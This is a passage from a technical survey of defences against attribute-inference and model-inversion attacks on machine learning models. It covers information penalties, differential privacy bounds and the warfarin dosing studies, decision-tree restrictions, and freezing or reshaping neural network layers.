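All the results so far are averages, which show information penalties at their best. Kabir and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that mutual information regularisation lowers the overall success of attribute inference but doesn't even out the differences between groups, and may widen them. They describe it as penalising the information between the sensitive attribute and the output, which is narrower than Wang and colleagues' penalty on the whole input.

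One experiment tested whether a stronger penalty would close the gap between an attack's accuracy on men and on women. It used networks trained on census records in which marital status and income had a correlation of 0.4 among men and 0.1 among women, with penalty weights ranging from 0.001 to 0.4. The gap closed only at high weights, where the model lost much of its accuracy.

They then tried a version called DAMIR, which calculates the penalty only on records from the exposed group, in this case men. It did slightly better against CSMIA, the attack that uses confidence scores, and narrowed the gap somewhat without much loss of accuracy. Closing the gap completely still reduced accuracy substantially. They found no way to narrow the gap against LOMIA, the label-only attack, without a significant loss of accuracy.

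A plausible reason is that marital status really does help to predict income among these men, so training to reduce the loss still favours using it. Kabir and colleagues' other defence, BCorr, first lowers the correlation in every group to that of the weakest group, which here would be 0.1, so using marital status reduces the loss less. They designed both methods and favour BCorr, and this is a single test on one dataset with an artificially chosen correlation. Still, it is among the few tests of an information penalty on the kind of tabular data where attribute inference matters most.

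### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Every method here has a weight that the defender must set. Published values are of little use because the same weight has different effects with different penalties and datasets. Wang and colleagues' procedure is a good example to follow. They train models at many weights, measure each model's leakage and quality, and plot one against the other. The defender can compare the resulting curve with that of any other defence.

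Suppose that marital status is the secret, that imputation is right 60% of the time in every group, and that the defender gets these (invented) results:

| Penalty weight | Model accuracy | Attack, everyone | Attack, most exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 70% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 68% | 82% |
| 0.03 | 83% | 65% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 63% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 60% | 62% |
| No penalty, attribute left out | 81% | 60% | 60% |

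A weight of 0.01 does not reduce accuracy, so there is no reason to go lower. A weight of 0.1 more than halves the leak's excess over imputation, but it is a bad choice because leaving the attribute out gives a more accurate model that leaks less. The remaining options are a weight of 0.03 and leaving the attribute out. Compared with 0.03, leaving it out would lower accuracy by 2 points and reduce leakage by 5 points on average and 20 points in the most exposed group. A defender who looked only at the averages might find 0.03 acceptable.

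Accuracy also drops sharply between weights of 0.1 and 0.3, much as it did in Peng and colleagues' face-recognition test. Increasing the weight by a factor of about three at each step is fine for a first pass, but the defender should then try more values just before the drop.

The defender should adapt the attack to each penalty weight by retraining any attack that learns from data, rescaling predictions that the penalty has squeezed together, and attacking a censored layer with a classifier at least as powerful as the one used to censor it. The defender should also train the model several times at each weight. Wang and colleagues averaged only three runs for neural networks. Because the defender picks the weight at which the attack happened to do badly, the final figures should be measured on people whose records were not used to choose it.

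## Differential privacy

None of the methods in the previous section comes with a guarantee, so a defender can find out how well they protect a model only by attacking it. Differential privacy (DP) guarantees a limit on how much any single record can affect the outcome of training, and this guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The training algorithm enforces the limit by adding random noise, so the same data can lead to many different models.

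Formally, a training algorithm $A$ is ε-differentially private if

$$\Pr[A(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in E]$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $E$ of possible models. At ε = 0 a record makes no difference, so the model can't learn anything from the data. At ε = 0.1 a record can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as likely, at ε = 1 about 2.7 times and at ε = 5 about 148 times. Many algorithms meet only a slightly weaker version, (ε, δ)-DP, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. In machine learning δ is typically far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

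The guarantee covers white-box attackers as well as black-box ones, because nothing that someone computes from the finished model can weaken it. But the same ε can stand for different amounts of protection. In some definitions $D'$ is $D$ with one record removed, and in others it is $D$ with one record replaced. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with ε = 1 for removal may only have ε = 2 for replacement. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that papers commonly report the figure for adding or removing a record. The basic guarantee also covers one record, not one person, so if a patient's five hospital stays are five records, the protection for that patient can be as weak as 5ε.

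### Noise in the finished parameters

The simplest method, *output perturbation*, trains the model normally and then adds noise to its parameters. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, describe it as follows:

1. Scale the data so that no record has very large values.
2. Find the parameters $w$, of length at most $R$, that minimise the average loss plus a weight penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$.
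3. Calculate the *sensitivity* Δ, which is the furthest that replacing one record could move those parameters. If $n$ is the number of records and ρ is the steepest slope of the loss for any single record, then

$$\Delta\le\frac{4(\rho+\lambda R)}{\lambda n}$$

4. Draw a random vector κ with probability density proportional to $\exp(-\varepsilon\lVert\kappa\rVert/\Delta)$ and add it to the parameters.

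The noise has to be large enough to hide a shift of size Δ. Halving ε doubles the noise, and doubling the number of records halves it if the weight penalty λ is fixed. The penalty keeps any one record from moving the parameters far, so a larger λ needs less noise, but it also moves the model further from the best fit.

The defender has to fix λ in advance, for instance from the number of records and ε, or choose it with a differentially private procedure. They can't just try many values and keep the one that works best on the training data, because that choice would depend on people's records.

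Output perturbation suits models such as linear and logistic regression, where calculating Δ is feasible. The calculation is infeasible for a neural network because its final parameters depend on the data in too complicated a way.

### Noise in every training step

Neural networks therefore usually get their noise during training. The standard method, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps. At each step, ordinary training takes a random batch of records and calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the loss. DP-SGD makes two changes:

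$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{K}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\psi\right)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, $B$ for the batch size and $g_i$ for the gradient of record $i$. The first change is *clipping*, which shortens any gradient longer than $K$ to length $K$. If $K$ is 1 and an unusual patient's gradient has length 5, that patient's influence on the model falls to a fifth. The second change is the random noise ψ, which is large enough to hide a contribution of length $K$.

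Every training step weakens the privacy guarantee. The simplest accounting method adds up the ε values of all the steps, which would make the total for a long training run too large to be useful. Finer methods, such as *Rényi DP*, give a much smaller total for the same noise. Drawing each batch at random also lowers the total, because any given record is absent from most steps.

The method takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate gradient for every record. In *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026), Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann report that a naive version of clipping can slow training of a three-layer network by a factor of 200.

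### What the guarantee bounds

Suppose that an attack tries to guess one person's sensitive attribute. Let $p$ be the probability that it succeeds when the person's record is in the training data, and $q$ the probability that it succeeds when someone else's record is there instead. Whether the attack succeeds depends only on which model comes out of training and on the attacker's own random choices. The definition therefore applies to the attack's success, and equally to its failure:

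$$p\le e^{\varepsilon}q \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-q\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)$$

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

$$p-q\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

Averaged over people, $p-q$ is the attribute advantage. With (ε, δ)-DP the numerator grows by 2δ, which hardly matters when δ is 0.00001.

Yeom and colleagues had proved a looser bound of $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ for membership inference. Their proof uses only the first inequality, and the same argument works for attribute inference.

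| ε | Largest possible attribute advantage | Yeom and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 147 |

The looser bound no longer limits attacks once ε passes 0.69, because it then exceeds 1, the maximum possible advantage. The tighter bound still rules out some attacks at ε = 1, but by ε = 5 it allows one that almost always works on patients in the training data and almost never works on others.

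These are worst cases. An advantage of 0.46 at ε = 1 requires the attack to be right for 27% of outsiders and 73% of training patients. If it is already right for 80% of outsiders, the second inequality limits it to 93% of training patients, an advantage of 0.13.

### What it leaves unbounded

Neither inequality limits $q$. An attack that is right for 80% of outsiders and 80% of training patients has an advantage of zero, so it is compatible with any ε, however small. This is the distribution leak described earlier, in which the attacker uses a pattern that the model would have learned even without the person's record.

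Wu and colleagues explain the limit by noting that differential privacy is a property of the training process, whereas the attack uses the finished model. They add that the guarantee limits how much an attacker's conclusion about someone depends on whether that person's data was used in training, but not how much it differs from what the attacker believed before seeing the model. No method could guarantee the latter in general, because people must be able to learn something from a useful model, and some attackers will know enough to apply what they learn to a particular person.

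Differential privacy can still allow attribute inference, and this was evident before anyone applied it to trained models. Cormode predicted people's occupation and marital status from noisy counts that were differentially private.

The guarantee is also harder to interpret when people's records are related. Fredrikson and colleagues cite Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who showed that correlated records can still reveal evidence that a person took part. Genetic data is an example, since a patient's relatives may be in the same dataset and share the patient's variants.

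### Warfarin: private models that harmed simulated patients

Fredrikson and colleagues ran the first full test on a medical model, using two methods. The *functional mechanism* adds noise to the coefficients of the loss function, then fits a linear regression by minimizing the noisy loss. *Private projected histograms* produce a noisy version of the whole dataset, which anyone can use to fit a model. They built 100 private models at each of five values of ε, from 0.25 to 100, and tried to infer patients' VKORC1 genotypes.

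With the functional mechanism at ε = 1, the attack beat the 36% baseline by only about 5 percentage points and worked no better on patients in the training data than on those held out. From ε = 5, it worked better on the training patients than on the others, and near ε = 20 it worked almost as well as on the unprotected model.

At every ε, the noisy datasets leaked more than the regressions and showed a gap between training and held-back patients. In some cases the gap was larger than for the unprotected regression. The guarantee allows a gap of up to 12 points even at ε = 0.25, so these gaps don't breach it. But they show that a private release of detailed data can expose people more than an unprotected release of a few coefficients.

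The researchers simulated a clinical trial to find out how the noise would affect patients. They drew simulated patients from the 853 held-back records and gave each a starting dose chosen in one of three ways: the standard fixed 10 mg, the ordinary genetic model, or a private model. A physiological model then predicted how each patient's blood would respond over 90 days, while a simulated clinic adjusted the dose at regular visits. They used the predicted clotting levels to calculate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

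No value of ε both kept the dose safe and protected the gene. At ε = 5 or below, the private regression did worse than fixed dosing on all three risks. Across the private methods, the risk of a bad outcome rose to as much as 1.26 times that of fixed dosing, which uses no genetic information and so leaks none. The private regression reduced the risks of stroke and death only at ε = 20 or above, where it no longer protected the gene.

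### Warfarin: better models that were easier to attack

Wu and colleagues showed that the functional mechanism, rather than differential privacy itself, caused much of the harm. They repeated the experiment with output perturbation on the same data and split. With λ and $R$ fixed in advance, the models were nearly as accurate as unprotected ones even at ε = 0.1. The functional mechanism needed ε = 5 or more to match them. The simulated risks of stroke, bleeding and death fell accordingly. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* has since tested another method on data from 5,052 warfarin patients and also presents it as an improvement on the functional mechanism.

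The attack improved along with the models:

| Method at ε = 0.2 | Mean squared error of the dose | Attack accuracy on VKORC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional mechanism | 22.57 | 35% |
| Output perturbation | 1.82 | 45% |

Against the functional mechanism, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common variant. Against output perturbation, it did about 9 points better, although both methods have the same ε. (The second row comes from an idealised version that chose its settings by looking at the training data, so it isn't strictly private. The version with settings fixed in advance gave very similar results.)

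The formula for attack success from the first section, $\Phi(\tau/2\sigma)$, helps explain this. The functional mechanism protected the gene mainly by producing a bad model. Its heavy noise scrambled the gene's coefficient, which determines the influence τ, and greatly increased the typical error σ, so the attacker had to infer the gene from predictions that were mostly noise. A better method restores the coefficient and reduces the error, and the attack starts working again.

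More data had the same effect. At ε = 0.5, when Wu and colleagues trained on 90% of the data available for each model instead of 10%, the error fell from 5.05 to 2.9 and the attack's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%. They also argue that if the best possible model is open to attack, and models become easier to attack as they approach it, then any improvement in accuracy at a fixed ε will eventually make the attack more effective. With enough records, the necessary noise shrinks towards zero, so the private model ends up close to the best one.

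Wu and colleagues measured these attacks on patients held out of the training data. Those patients' records had no effect on the model, so the guarantee could not have helped them. It does limit how much more accurate an attack can be on patients in the training data. If an attack is 45% accurate on held-out patients, ε = 0.2 allows at most 55% accuracy on training patients.

### Hospital and census records

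Jayaraman and Evans tested differential privacy on neural networks by adding noise to the gradients, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise removed the overfitting, but it cut the accuracy of the hospital network, which predicts surgical procedures, from 46% to 30% on new records. The census network's accuracy stayed at 86%.

The next table shows the neuron attack without the imputation that the researchers combined with it in the earlier results. The columns again show how many auxiliary records the attacker held.

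| PPV of the top 100 | Hospital: 5,000 | 500 | 50 | Census: 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron attack, ordinary training | 49% | 52% | 47% | 85% | 82% | 67% |
| Neuron attack, ε = 1 | 49% | 48% | 46% | 88% | 85% | 76% |
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% | 91% | 25% | 55% |

On the hospital data, the differences between the first two rows are within the variation between runs. On the census data, the attack became slightly more successful. The ten neurons most correlated with Asian race had an average correlation of 0.38 under private training, up from 0.29. The increase is small compared with the variation between runs, but it appeared in nearly every setting. A network that can't rely on individual records may rely more on broad patterns, which could explain the increase, though Jayaraman and Evans did not test this.

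The attribute advantage of 1 point and the gain over imputation of 22 points, both mentioned earlier, belong to different attackers. The advantage is for an attacker with 5,000 auxiliary records and the gain is for one with 50. Another version of the attack, which multiplies the neuron score by the imputed probability, had a PPV of 62% on training patients and 55% on outsiders. That is a larger gap, though still small next to the 46 points that ε = 1 allows. (The comparison is loose, because the bound applies to success rates and not to PPV.)

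### A tighter bound from Fano's inequality

The general bound holds even for the worst possible record. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2023) studies how much an attacker could learn in more realistic cases. The attacker sees the model's parameters and knows all the training data except one field of one record. That field can take $M$ values.

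They start from Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects uncertainty with mistakes. If $X$ is the secret value, $I$ is the mutual information between it and the model, and $t$ is the probability that the attacker guesses wrong, then

$$H(X)-I\le h(t)+t\ln(M-1)$$

$H(X)$ is the attacker's uncertainty before seeing the model, so the left-hand side is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The right-hand side is the most uncertainty that an attacker with error rate $t$ could have, where $h(t)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $t$. An attacker who is still very uncertain must therefore make many mistakes. Differential privacy limits how large $I$ can be, so one can solve numerically for the smallest possible $t$.

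In the warfarin data, the three VKORC1 variants occur in 36.7%, 33.9% and 29.4% of patients, which gives an initial uncertainty of 1.09 in natural-log units. If the model carries 0.02 units of information about a patient's gene, the inequality implies that $t$ is at least 56%, so the attacker can be right at most 44% of the time, compared with 36.7% for always guessing the most common variant.

Guo and colleagues trained a warfarin regression with output perturbation and calculated how far changing one patient's gene would move the parameters. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the attacker could close at most about a tenth of the gap between the 36.7% baseline and certainty, which means being right about 43% of the time. The model's error rose only moderately. At the corresponding ε of about 2, the general bound would allow an advantage of 0.76. Three attacks designed to detect traces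 of the patient's gene in the parameters all stayed below the new limit.

They also found that a larger ε can be acceptable when the secret has many possible values. If the values are equally likely, the ε that gives a certain level of protection grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of values. A ten-digit number at ε = 23 is about as safe as a yes-or-no secret at ε = 1. This doesn't help much with attribute inference, where the secret usually has only a few possible values, as with a gene variant, ethnicity or marital status.

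### Why the four results agree

Guo and colleagues found useful protection at ε = 2, whereas Jayaraman and Evans found none at ε = 1. The two results are compatible because they measure different things:

| Test | ε | People attacked | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson and colleagues | 1 | Training and held-back patients | Commonest variant | 5 points better |
| | | | Training against held-back patients | No difference |
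| Wu and colleagues | 0.2 | Held-back patients | Commonest variant | 9 points better |
| Jayaraman and Evans | 1 | Training patients | Outsiders | 1 point better |
| | | | Imputation from 50 records | 22 points better |
| Guo and colleagues | about 2 | One training patient | Commonest variant | At most about 6 points better |

Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who already has every record except one patient's, so the attacker can't learn anything important about the population from the model. The attacker can only look for the trace left by that patient's record, and the noise hides most of it. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't have the other records and learns the relation between gene and dose from the model. If the model is accurate, the noise doesn't hide that relation from anyone. A hospital could therefore meet Guo and colleagues' limit, and the 2014 attack could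 still work on its patients.

In every comparison of training patients with outsiders at ε = 1 or below, differential privacy kept the gap between the two groups within its limit. The attack failed on everyone only when the noise had also ruined the model. Heavy noise may also explain why the differentially private generator in Golob, Pentyala and De Cock's test of synthetic data protected outsiders as well as participants. The table was small, so the noise was probably large enough to obscure the population patterns too. With more records, the protection for outsiders would probably fade.

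### Guarantees for one attribute

Ordinary differential privacy hides the whole record, even if only one field is sensitive, and the extra noise makes the model less accurate. Mahloujifar and colleagues propose *feature differential privacy*, which treats part of each record as public. The definition is the same as before, except that $D$ and $D'$ may differ only in records whose public parts are identical:

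$$\Psi(x)=\Psi(x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two versions of the record, and Ψ returns the public part. For a warfarin patient, Ψ might return everything except the gene variant. Training then has to give nearly the same distribution of models whichever variant the patient has, but that distribution may depend heavily on the patient's age and weight.

Mahloujifar and colleagues trained such models by adapting DP-SGD so that each step draws two separate batches of data, because a more direct adaptation would have lost the benefit of random sampling. Their most striking result came from generating pictures of animal faces at ε = 8, with a blurred version of each training picture treated as public. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures fell from 286.7 under ordinary DP to 101.9. They also report a better balance between privacy and accuracy for classifiers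 on tabular data.

This variant gives up protection against membership inference, because the public fields may be enough to identify someone. It also can't stop a distribution leak. Any model that satisfies ordinary differential privacy for replaced records also satisfies this weaker version at the same ε, so if ordinary differential privacy doesn't hide the relation between gene and dose, the variant won't either.

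Other definitions divide the record differently. *Label DP* protects only the outcome the model predicts. *Selective DP* protects the sensitive words in a text, and *partial DP* gives stronger protection when fewer attributes are sensitive.

The defender can also randomise the sensitive field before training. *Randomised response* keeps each person's true value with probability $1-q$ and otherwise replaces it with a value drawn at random. For a secret with two values and $q$ = 0.5, three quarters of people end up with their true value, and ε for that field is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the two values are equally common, a simple regression on the randomised field finds only half the true effect. Unlike ordinary DP, this directly reduces the attribute's influence, so it also weakens the standard attack on people outside the training data. But the reduced influence also makes predictions less accurate,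 and an attacker who knows $q$ can restore the effect by doubling it.

### Guarantees for the distribution

The remaining leak comes from the population, and Mahloujifar and colleagues review several privacy definitions that aim to protect the population itself. *Attribute privacy* is meant to hide overall properties of a dataset, such as the share of women in it, and *distributional privacy* concerns what a release reveals about the source of the data. *Inferential privacy* allows for correlations between people's records, such as those between relatives. Mahloujifar and colleagues know of no training algorithm that satisfies it while using non-sensitive attributes.

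These definitions are useful when the overall property is secret, for instance when a company doesn't want competitors to know who its customers are. They don't resolve the warfarin case, because the property to hide would be the relation between gene and dose, and a model that hides that relation can't use it to choose a dose.

There is still little evidence on how well any of these variants protects against attribute inference. Samuelson (2026) describes a test that would help, in which an attacker trains a classifier on differentially private inputs and the defender compares the classifier's success with that of a baseline without access to them. The comparison shows how much the protected data adds to ordinary imputation, which most tests of differential privacy have not measured.

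### Choosing ε

For attribute inference, the most useful way to read ε is as a limit on odds. Consider an attacker who already knows the population pattern and has estimated the probability that a person has the sensitive value. The trace of the person's own record in the model can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. (This assumes pure ε-DP for replaced records, and that the person's record is independent of the others.)

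| ε | From 10% to at most | From 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 62% |
| 1 | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 45% | 88% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% |

For a field with few values, an ε of 1 or less gives a meaningful guarantee, and an ε of 5 gives almost none. If one person can have several records, the defender should divide the target ε by the largest number of records per person, or limit that number before training.

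A larger ε may still work well in practice. As *DeSIA* notes, the guarantees of DP-SGD usually assume an attacker stronger than real ones, so defenders commonly combine them with attack tests. Guo and colleagues' calculation can also justify an ε such as 2. But a defender who relies on it should describe the protection as specific to this dataset and kind of attacker, not as the worst-case guarantee usually associated with differential privacy.

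The defender should then train models at several values of ε and measure how much each value harms the model's performance at its intended use. Average error, for example, would not have shown Fredrikson and colleagues how many more simulated patients might bleed or die. Trying more than one algorithm can also help, since on the warfarin data changing the algorithm mattered more than changing ε from 0.1 to 5. A small ε is more practical with a large dataset, and may leave a model trained on a small one useless.

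Differential privacy helps most when the attribute advantage is large or when taking part is itself a secret. A defender can then promise people, including unusual people whose risk is hidden by averages, that contributing their records will hardly increase what an attacker can infer about them. If the attribute advantage is already close to zero and the gain over imputation is large, a smaller ε will mostly make the model worse. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that where privacy and usefulness fundamentally conflict, no method of releasing the model will work, and restricting access may be best.

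## Restricting the structure of the model

Differential privacy leaves population patterns in place, so a defender may also want to decide in advance which parts of a model can use the sensitive attribute, or can learn from private data at all. Decision trees are the clearest example, because anyone who has the tree can look up where it uses each field.

### Where the attribute sits in a decision tree

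A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as "Over 40?", and each path of answers ends in a leaf with a prediction. Each question is called a *split*, and the training algorithm chooses the one that best separates the outcomes at that point. The white-box attack that Fredrikson and colleagues ran on BigML's trees in 2015 uses the number of training records in each leaf. For each possible value of the secret, the attacker finds the leaf the target would reach and multiplies the number of records there by how common the value is. The attacker then guesses the value with the highest score.

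Suppose that a survey covers 1,000 people, of whom 200 have cheated on a partner. These two invented trees predict how people like their steak:

Tree A

- Gambles?
  - No: leaf with 820 people
  - Yes: has cheated?
    - Yes: leaf with 150 people
    - No: leaf with 30 people

Tree B

- Has cheated?
  - Yes: gambles?
    - Yes: leaf with 150 people
    - No: leaf with 50 people
  - No: over 40?
    - Yes: leaf with 400 people
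    - No: leaf with 400 people

For a gambler in tree A, "cheated" scores 150 × 0.2 = 30 and "not cheated" scores 30 × 0.8 = 24. The attacker guesses "cheated" and is right about 150 of the 180 gamblers. Non-gamblers reach the same leaf whichever answer the attacker fills in, so the attacker guesses the more common answer. For a gambler in tree B, "cheated" still scores 30, but "not cheated" scores 400 × 0.8 = 320. The leaf of 400 also contains people who don't gamble, so its size is a poor indicator of how many gamblers have cheated. The attacker therefore guesses "not cheated" for everyone, which they could do without a model.

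Fredrikson and colleagues changed the training algorithm to test how much it matters where the sensitive attribute appears in a decision tree. Their version considers that attribute for a split only after selecting ℓ − 1 other attributes, then excludes it from later splits. Using the survey about steak and risk-taking, with infidelity as the sensitive attribute, they drew 100 random samples, each containing 90% of the data, and trained a tree on every sample for each ℓ from 1 to 12.

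The attack failed more often when the attribute was near the top or the bottom of the tree. The top was the best position, since it gave the most accurate trees and the attack was only 1% more accurate than always guessing "no". When the attribute was near the bottom, the trees seldom used it. The number of splits on it peaked at ℓ = 8 and fell to about a sixth of that at ℓ = 12, probably because further splits had little left to gain. Many people were then in the same situation as the non-gamblers in tree A. The number of splits doesn't explain why the top position worked, because a split at the top affects everyone. The reason may be a mismatch between leaves, as in tree B.

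This is preliminary evidence from one attribute in one small dataset, and the trees predicted the outcome correctly only 30% to 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues' comparison of the rule with MID adds little, because it used the same survey. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of the risk, because an attack that is only 1% better than guessing could still expose a few people with near certainty. On BigML's unprotected tree, the attack classified 86.4% of people correctly, compared with 82.9% for always guessing "no", but everyone it identified as a "yes" had answered yes.

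Fredrikson and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the defence, and tree B suggests how an attacker might. Changing the answer about cheating sends the target to a different half of the tree. If the two halves predict different things, an attacker who knows how the target likes steak can check which answer gives the right prediction. CSMIA and LOMIA make this kind of comparison, and Mehnaz and colleagues showed in 2022 that both work on decision trees. A defender should run them before relying on the top position. (The 2015 paper also proposed rounding confidence scores, which limits what the model reveals and leaves its structure alone.)

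### Training trees to rely less on the attribute

Goldsteen, Ezov and Farkash (2020), in *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training*, set out to reduce how much a tree relies on a sensitive attribute $f$, wherever it appears. They measured this reliance by the attribute's *importance*:

$$\text{Imp}(f)=\sum_i\big(S(i)-E(l_i)-E(r_i)\big)\cdot\frac{n_i}{N}$$

The sum runs over every point $i$ where the tree splits on $f$. $S(i)$ is the entropy of the outcomes there, which measures how mixed they are. $E(l_i)$ and $E(r_i)$ are the entropies of the two branches below, each weighted by the share of the point's records that go into it. The last factor is the share of all $N$ training records that reach the point. A split that removes 1 bit of entropy therefore counts ten times as much at the top of the tree as at a point that a tenth of the records reach. Software normally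 scales the results so that the importances of all attributes add up to 1.

They tried three ways to lower the importance:

- **A penalty on splits.** The algorithm looks for the split that leaves the least entropy. For a sensitive attribute, it first multiplies that entropy by $1+w$, where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If a split on a gene leaves 0.5 bits and $w$ is 0.4, the split counts as leaving 0.7, and a split on age that leaves 0.6 wins.
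- **A limit on levels.** The algorithm may not split on the attribute until it reaches a chosen depth. After that it may do so as often as it likes, but each split affects fewer people.
- **A limit on the number of splits.** The algorithm stops using the attribute after a set number of splits. It builds the tree level by level, so that one side can't use up the whole allowance.

The penalty hardly affects the attributes that matter most, those that separate the outcomes almost perfectly, because they leave little entropy for it to multiply.

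The researchers tested these methods on 12,958 records from Nursery, the dataset of nursery school applications, and 24,455 from the General Social Survey (GSS), the US survey that includes the question about X-rated films. Besides single trees, they trained two kinds of model that combine many trees. A random forest pools the predictions of trees grown on random samples of the data, and AdaBoost trains each new tree to concentrate on earlier mistakes. The table lists the models for which each method worked on at least one attribute:

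| Method | Nursery | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on splits | AdaBoost | Decision tree, AdaBoost |
| Limit on levels | Decision tree | Decision tree, AdaBoost |
| Limit on number of splits | All three | All three |

Limiting the number of splits was the most dependable method, although one success per cell is a lenient standard. The limits apply to each tree separately, so a forest of 100 trees that each allow one split on the attribute can still use it 100 times.

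The effect on accuracy varied by attribute. Age and number of children were the most important attributes in the GSS models, yet in some cases Goldsteen and colleagues could reduce their importance to zero without lowering accuracy. For other attributes, any reduction lowered accuracy considerably. The researchers also penalised up to six attributes at once in a Nursery tree. Penalising all six reduced their combined importance by about half, from 0.507 to 0.243, and the tree was 92.2% accurate. The researchers consider this a very small loss. But in another of their experiments, a Nursery tree with a loose limit on six attributes was 97.6% accurate, so the penalty may have lowered accuracy by several percentage points.

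They attacked only single decision trees. In each dataset they chose one attribute essential to the model as the secret: whether a person was "very happy" in the GSS, and whether a family's social situation was "problematic" in Nursery. The black-box attacker trained a neural network to predict the secret from the other fields and the model's output. The white-box attacker tried both values and, if only one gave the known outcome, chose that one. Otherwise the attacker compared leaf sizes, much as in the 2015 attack. As a baseline, another neural network predicted the secret from the other fields alone.

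The attacks became less accurate as the attribute's importance fell, while the baseline stayed about the same. In the GSS tree, the importance of happiness fell from 0.315 to as little as 0.005. Two further experiments help to show that importance was the cause:

- Restricting six other attributes in the Nursery tree reduced its accuracy from 97.6% to 90.0%, but the attack on the social attribute worked about as well as before. Making a model worse does not in itself protect the secret.
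- Restricting up to 17 other attributes in the GSS tree raised the importance of happiness to 0.977. The attacks became more successful, although the tree's accuracy hardly changed.

The GSS experiment also shows that protecting one sensitive attribute can expose another, because a tree that can't use one attribute will rely more on the others. Defenders should therefore list every sensitive attribute before training.

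The comparison with the baseline is less informative than it looks, because the baseline did not include the outcome. An attacker who knew the outcome but had no access to the model might have done as well as the black-box attack.

Importance is also an average over everyone. A split that affects 1% of people adds very little to it, even though their predictions may depend entirely on the secret. A limit on levels pushes splits towards such small groups, so the defender should check the attack's success within them as well as overall.

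Ordinary training settings affect a tree's structure too. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that the ranking of settings by privacy risk was the same across datasets and that risk was not correlated with accuracy. A defender could use such a ranking to avoid training some risky models. It is less clear that this would help against attribute inference, because a setting such as a minimum leaf size limits how closely a tree fits individual records but doesn't stop the tree from using the sensitive attribute.

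### The depth of a neural network

A neural network has no splits to restrict, but its designer does choose how many layers it has. Kabir and colleagues tested whether that choice matters by attacking small networks trained on census records, with marital status as the secret:

| Hidden layers | CSMIA, everyone | LOMIA, everyone | CSMIA, most exposed 5% | LOMIA, most exposed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
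| 2 | 60.7% | 60.8% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 62.6% | 61.2% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 63.8% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.0% |

They conclude that the architecture of such networks doesn't influence their vulnerability. CSMIA became slightly more accurate with depth, but the 3-point difference may be due to chance variation between training runs. The result fits their view that the leak comes from the correlation between marital status and income, which networks of all these depths can learn. However, the networks were tiny (the three-layer version had 56 hidden neurons), so the test provides little evidence about much larger models.

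### Freezing the early layers

Researchers have tried more drastic changes to image classifiers to prevent face reconstruction. The strongest attacks are white-box. The attacker uses a second network to generate a realistic face, passes the face through the classifier, and calculates how to adjust it to make the classifier more confident that it shows the target. This calculation runs backwards through the layers, and its result is the *gradient*. The attacker repeats these steps many times. Researchers usually report *attack accuracy*, the share of the final images that a separate classifier recognises as the target.

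*Model Inversion Robustness* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposed a transfer-learning defence called TL-DMI. The defender first trains the whole network on a public dataset, then freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones on the private images. The private images never change the frozen parameters, so those parameters can't store anything about those images.

The method works only if the early layers matter more for the attack than for classification. To check this, the researchers calculated each layer's *Fisher information*, which measures how sensitive a result is to small changes in the layer's parameters. The first few layers mattered most for reconstructing faces and the last few for classifying them. This may be because early layers detect edges and patches of colour, which are similar in public and private photographs.

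In one test on a ResNet-18 face classifier, training only 8.9 million of its 11.7 million parameters on private data cut attack accuracy from 88.5% to 22.4%. The classifier's own accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.1%. That loss doesn't explain the protection, because attacks still succeeded 91.7% of the time against an ordinary network whose training was stopped at about 91% accuracy.

The protection varied by network and attack. On the face classifier FaceNet64, one attack's accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 73.4%, while the classifier's own accuracy fell by 5 points. On photographs of dogs, attack accuracy fell from 91.9% to 60.9%, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.5%. Freezing too many layers made another network too inaccurate to use.

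### Removing skip connections

Many modern networks contain *skip connections*, which carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output. If $z_i$ is the input and $g_i$ is the block's own calculation, the output is

$$z_{i+1}=z_i+g_i(z_i)$$

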